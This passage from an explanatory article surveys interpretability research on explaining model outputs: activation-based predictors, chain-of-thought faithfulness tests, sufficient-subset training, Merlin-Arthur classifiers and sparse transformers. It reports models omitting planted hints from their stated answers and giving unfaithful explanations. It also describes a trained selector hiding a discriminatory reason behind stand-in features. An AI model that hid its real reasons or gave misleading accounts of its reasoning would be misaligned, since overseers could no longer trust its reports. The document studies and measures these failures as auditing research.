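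They then asked a second model, Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It read the conversation and, in some runs, could also question an activation oracle, read autoencoder texts or look up active features. The score is the probability that it rates a random edit that works above a random edit that doesn't:

| What the predictor could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
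| Activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Autoencoder texts | 0.808 |
| Features with labels | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, the autoencoder texts lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654. The texts usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 edits that worked.

Bazzani and Mossing saw something similar. They showed Qwen 30 exam questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge decided from the verbaliser's text whether the mark had caused the error. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have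 done on a different input.

Opus 4.6 once reported the answer to a sum as 491 although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. This is a good short explanation of one output. But Karvonen and colleagues described this case and three others from the same paper to older Claude models, without any internal data, and these models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The autoencoder added evidence for one guess over the others, which is useful only if its text is reliable.

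The test covers only behaviours whose cause a simple edit can reveal, and the predictor could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues chose these behaviours because their answers can be checked, but an auditor may need the tools most when no edit can settle the question.

### The model's own account

The easiest way to get a short explanation is to ask the model. A reply such as "I chose B because the contract was signed in May" may accurately describe why the model chose B, or it may be a reason that would sound right for any model that chose B.

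When a model writes out reasoning before its answer, often called a chain of thought, the answer depends on that text. The reasoning is therefore part of the computation, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But it may leave out things that affected the answer, because each token also depends on the prompt and on activations that the text doesn't record.

Researchers test for omissions by planting a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) counted mentions separately in the reasoning and in the final answer:

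| Model | Hint mentioned in reasoning | Hint mentioned in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These three models had the widest gaps. Someone who reads only their answers gets a shorter explanation that omits the hint. Mentioning a hint is also weaker than explaining its role, since a model can mention a hint that made no difference to its answer.

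Karvonen and colleagues asked models whether their verdict on a user's personal conflict would change if the user's own opinion of who was at fault were removed. Qwen3-8B always answered yes, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered no. The right answer was yes in half the cases, so both models did no better than chance.

Other tests are more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They did this with and without the explanation, and the score is

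gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because it has removed 30% of the errors. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with human readers as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

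Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it avoids taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

A gain in prediction doesn't show that the model reported its own process. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude, so the replacements provided around 90% of the benefit. Most of what readers learned was how models in general tend to judge such cases, and only the small remainder could come from a model's knowledge of itself.

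Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 50% to about 87% on the question about the user's opinion. But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen's behaviour predicted the effects of other edits just as well. Both studies' results can be right, because models had to give an explanation in one and a yes or no in the other.

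Training models to write better explanations was less successful. The trained explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones with specific, confident statements about what would change the answer, many of which were false.

A model's account of its reasoning can leave out the cause of its output, so Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare the account with attribution graphs in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. They pick a few important tokens in each sentence of the reasoning, trace attribution graphs for them and compress each graph into a list of numbers. They then measure how far the relations between these lists differ from the relations between the model's activations for the same sentences. A large difference suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful. Shen and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on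 four datasets, but their labels come from visible signs of unfaithfulness, so the scores don't show how well the method finds omissions that leave no trace in the text.

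## Networks trained to have short explanations

The methods so far explain networks that have already been trained. Engineers can also train a network to have shorter explanations, and how much accuracy it loses depends on the task. In the threshold example, a network that simply outputs x1 is right on 14 of the 16 inputs, and every one of its outputs has a one-feature explanation. If the two exceptions, 1000 and 0111, never occur in practice, the network loses no accuracy. This approach doesn't work for parity, because a network that ignores even one input is right only half the time.

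### Training a network to mark a sufficient set

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur propose sufficient subset training, which gives a network a second output with one number between 0 and 1 for each input feature. Each training step runs the network twice:

1. Run it on the input x to get a label and the numbers.
2. Let S be the features whose number is at least 0.5.
3. Keep S, replace the other features and run the network again.
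4. Adjust the weights to lower the combined loss.

The combined loss is

prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · size loss

The prediction loss compares the first label with the correct one. The faithfulness loss compares the second run's output with the first label, even if that label is wrong. The size loss is the sum of the numbers, so a larger ξ produces smaller sets. The replacement values can be fixed, random, or chosen by an attack that searches for nearby values that change the label.

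The table compares networks trained against such attacks, within a radius of 0.12, with three methods that explain ordinary networks after training. Each cell gives the average share of pixels in the set, then the share of sets that withstood an attack on the other pixels:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subset training | 1.4%, 99% | 13%, 90% | 0.5%, 81% |
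| SIS, a search by Carter and others | 2.4%, 98% | 0.9%, 85% | 0.15%, 77% |
| Anchors | 9%, 98% | 21%, 86% | 20%, 89% |
| Gradient search | 40%, 98% | 61%, 92% | 79%, 91% |

The trained networks do best on both measures only on MNIST. On the other two datasets, SIS finds smaller sets, but they fail more often. The trained networks' clearest advantage is speed, because they produce the set along with the label, while SIS and gradient search took more than four minutes per ImageNet photograph. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but fell by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Training also takes at least twice as much computation.

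A failed attack doesn't prove that a set is sufficient, so these guarantees are weaker than a verifier's. Training against attacks also makes the labels more stable, which can by itself shorten sufficient sets. The ordinary networks in the other rows didn't have this advantage.

The size of the sets also depends on what replaces the rest of the input. On MNIST, the average set had about 5 pixels when random values replaced the others, 11 when attacks altered them, and 186 when black replaced them. For film reviews, the trained language models kept 29% of the tokens when a blank token replaced the rest and 50% when random tokens did. In a 200-token review, that is about 60 to 100 tokens, too many for a short explanation. But these sets preserved the label in at least 95% of cases, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

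### When the displayed features are only convenient

The network's label comes from the first run, which uses the whole input. A classifier could recognise a ship by the sea around it and then mark pixels on the hull, as long as those pixels are enough to produce "ship" in the second run. The marked pixels would then be sufficient for the label without being the reason for it.

One solution uses two networks, a selector that picks some features and a predictor that receives only those. Features that the selector leaves out can't contribute to the prediction, a guarantee that *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls "certification of exclusion". But they can still influence which features the selector picks, and that choice can carry information. According to *Hide&Seek* (2026), Jethani and colleagues proved in 2021 that if there are at least as many features as classes, the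 selector can encode the label in the positions it picks. When classifying images of digits, for example, it could reserve one of the 784 pixels for each of the ten digits.

In a subtler version, the explanation omits a feature that determines which other features matter. Suppose the output equals x2 when x1 is 1, and x3 when x1 is 0. The selector can show only x2 or only x3 and leave out x1, because the predictor can infer x1 from which one is shown. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, which adds noise to the selection so that the predictor can't rely on information encoded in the choice of features.

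Sufficient subset training has the same weakness in principle, because the same network both selects the pixels and classifies the image from them. Five pixels that identify a digit amid random noise could be such a code.

### A helpful prover and a deceptive one

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, add an opponent to discourage these codes. One of two selectors, Merlin or Morgana, gives a classifier called Arthur a few features of an input. Merlin selects features to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana selects them to lead it to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which selector chose the features, and it may answer "don't know".

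Suppose Arthur has to distinguish photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and both kinds contain sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right. But Morgana can then show him the sky from a boat photograph, and he will answer "island". To avoid this, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show part of the boat.

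The theorem turns success in this game into a lower limit on how informative Merlin's features are. If Merlin shows a feature of some input, its precision is the probability that a random input with the same feature belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails to find the right class with Merlin's features, and ε_s the share on which Morgana gets him to choose a wrong one, each taken for the worse of two classes. Then

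average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) · ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) · ε_s / B)

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. α compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs that contain the kind of feature Merlin uses. If Morgana searches poorly, α is small and a low ε_s proves little.

κ measures how unevenly features can cluster in the two classes. Suppose one class has six pictures with a different fish in each and one picture with six different fruits. The other class has six pictures with one of those fruits in each and one picture with all six fish. If Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur goes wrong on only 2 of the 14 pictures. But each particular fish appears once in each class, so its precision is only 1/2. Here κ is 6.

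With ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.01 and α = B = 1, the guaranteed precision is 94% if κ is 1, 85% if κ is 10, and 44%, worse than a coin flip, if κ is 100. Wäldchen and colleagues can't calculate κ for a realistic dataset, and when any set of pixels counts as a feature, the only general upper bound on κ is exponential in the number of pixels. They assume that κ and 1/α stay moderate, and suggest that Merlin would have trouble finding features like the fish even if a dataset contained them.

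Their experiment on census data shows how the game can expose a hidden reason. They trained a system to accept only men, let Merlin show one feature per person, and penalised him for showing "sex". When Morgana's success didn't count, Merlin showed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, which hid the continuing discrimination. When it did count, he went back to showing "sex". A larger penalty made him hide it again, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the system no longer discriminated reliably. An auditor could use this by running a separate Morgana against a hiring system. The test requires a Morgana at least about as capable as the system's Merlin, and it can't prevent Merlin from using stand-ins for sex that really are informative, such as marital status.

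On pairs of handwritten digits, the guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as it should be if the assumptions hold. The two were close when the explanation contained many pixels, but the guaranteed precision dropped sharply when it contained very few.

Larger images are harder. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pixel version was only 15% accurate on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object, and 35% on ImageNet. The researchers then used a pretrained network to score each image for many concepts described in words, and let Merlin pick 32 of them. Accuracy rose to 83% on CIFAR-100 and 67% on ImageNet, compared with 81% and 76% for an ordinary network, and Morgana almost never succeeded. But the explanation starts from the concept scores, so it doesn't cover how the pretrained network calculated them. The paper also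 uses the precision theorem as motivation and doesn't measure its quantities, because κ and α can't in general be estimated from data.

### Setting most weights to zero

These methods shorten lists of features, but they don't simplify what the classifier does with them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) try to simplify the internal computation of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost all the weights are non-zero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they keep.

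They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks that each require choosing between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask that deletes as many nodes as possible while the remaining circuit still does the task well. Deleting a node means fixing its activation at its average value. The resulting circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits found in dense models that predict code about equally well.

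The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the prediction.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. This suggests that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

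Each circuit explains a task rather than a single output, because the same mask applies to every prompt. A post announcing the work describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". One circuit can therefore explain many outputs, but like the neuron circuits for verb agreement, it explains only the choice between two tokens.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists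 this as a problem.

### Pruning can create a circuit

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with small story-writing models. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with weaker results on the third. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". The choice of what to delete can therefore produce behaviour that the full model would not be expected to show.

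Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned the model using sentences in which the two names had different genders. Two rules give the right pronoun in such sentences: match the first name's gender, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it mostly followed the first rule. But on these same-gender sentences, many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave the right pronoun almost no probability, as the second rule would.

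Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Gao and colleagues replaced deleted activations with averages. Drori used zeros, which usually gave smaller circuits, but suspects that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, however, even the pronoun circuit needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues showed that removing their circuits badly damages performance on the task, but acknowledge that the circuits fail stricter tests, such as replacing the deleted activations with values from other texts. A commenter on Drori's post suggests deleting some of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen either at random or to do damage, so that pruning can't rely on errors that happen to cancel.

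### Twelve neurons for one prediction

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) explains single outputs of a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The model limits neuron activity instead of connections. In each feed-forward layer, only the 8 strongest of 8,192 neurons stay active for each token.

For a given prompt, they rank neurons by their effect on the probability P of the predicted token, and search for a small set that reproduces it. Two ratios measure the result:

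faithfulness F = P(only the circuit's neurons kept) / P(full model)

completeness C = P(the circuit's neurons removed) / P(full model)

Lower completeness is better here, whereas higher is better for the attribution-graph score of the same name. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons for this prediction has F = 0.96 and C = 0.20. Some of its neurons respond to words such as "something", one represents hunger, and others promote "eat". Reversing and amplifying the hunger neuron's activation sharply lowered the probability of "eat" and raised that of unrelated verbs such as "spin".

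Over 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach F = 0.95. The smallest needed 3 and the largest 49, but for one prompt 50 neurons were not enough. The three-neuron circuit predicts "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the". Removing it leaves 90% of the original probability, so other neurons can produce the same answer.

Twelve neurons are few enough to examine individually, although specifying which 12 of the model's 40,960 neurons they are takes about 155 bits. But the circuits include only feed-forward neurons and leave attention unexplained. The model assigned its answer a probability of at least 80% on every prompt, and F covers one token instead of the whole distribution. Drori's concern about pruning applies here too, because the search selects neurons by their effect on the probability that F measures. The paper gives circuit sizes only for the sparse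 model, so we can't tell how much the training shortened them.

Limiting the number of active neurons seems to reduce efficiency less than making the weights sparse. The model predicts text about as well as a dense one with an eighth as many feed-forward neurons. Across the 35 models in the study, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

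### Explaining the model people use

A sparse model's circuits may not explain a dense model that gives the same answers, because the dense model may compute them differently. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These tests show that some signals in the two models correspond, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit.

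Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model itself. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that contain mostly zeros. Each unit between A and B then reads from a few places and writes to a few others. The method chooses A and B to minimise

E[‖hW − hAB‖²]

where h is an activation from real text, with a limit on the number of non-zero entries. For the same sufficiency and necessity, the resulting circuits generally had fewer edges than those from transcoders, and fitting them took less than 1% as much data. The largest model tested was Qwen3.5-27B, with 27 billion weights, but there the method replaced only one matrix. Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices only in GPT-2 Small, where they had to train the non-zero entries further to keep errors from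 accumulating.

Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to learn which mechanisms to look for in larger ones. They also suggest connecting a sparse model to a frontier model only for a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception. Even if this works, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and they think capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.
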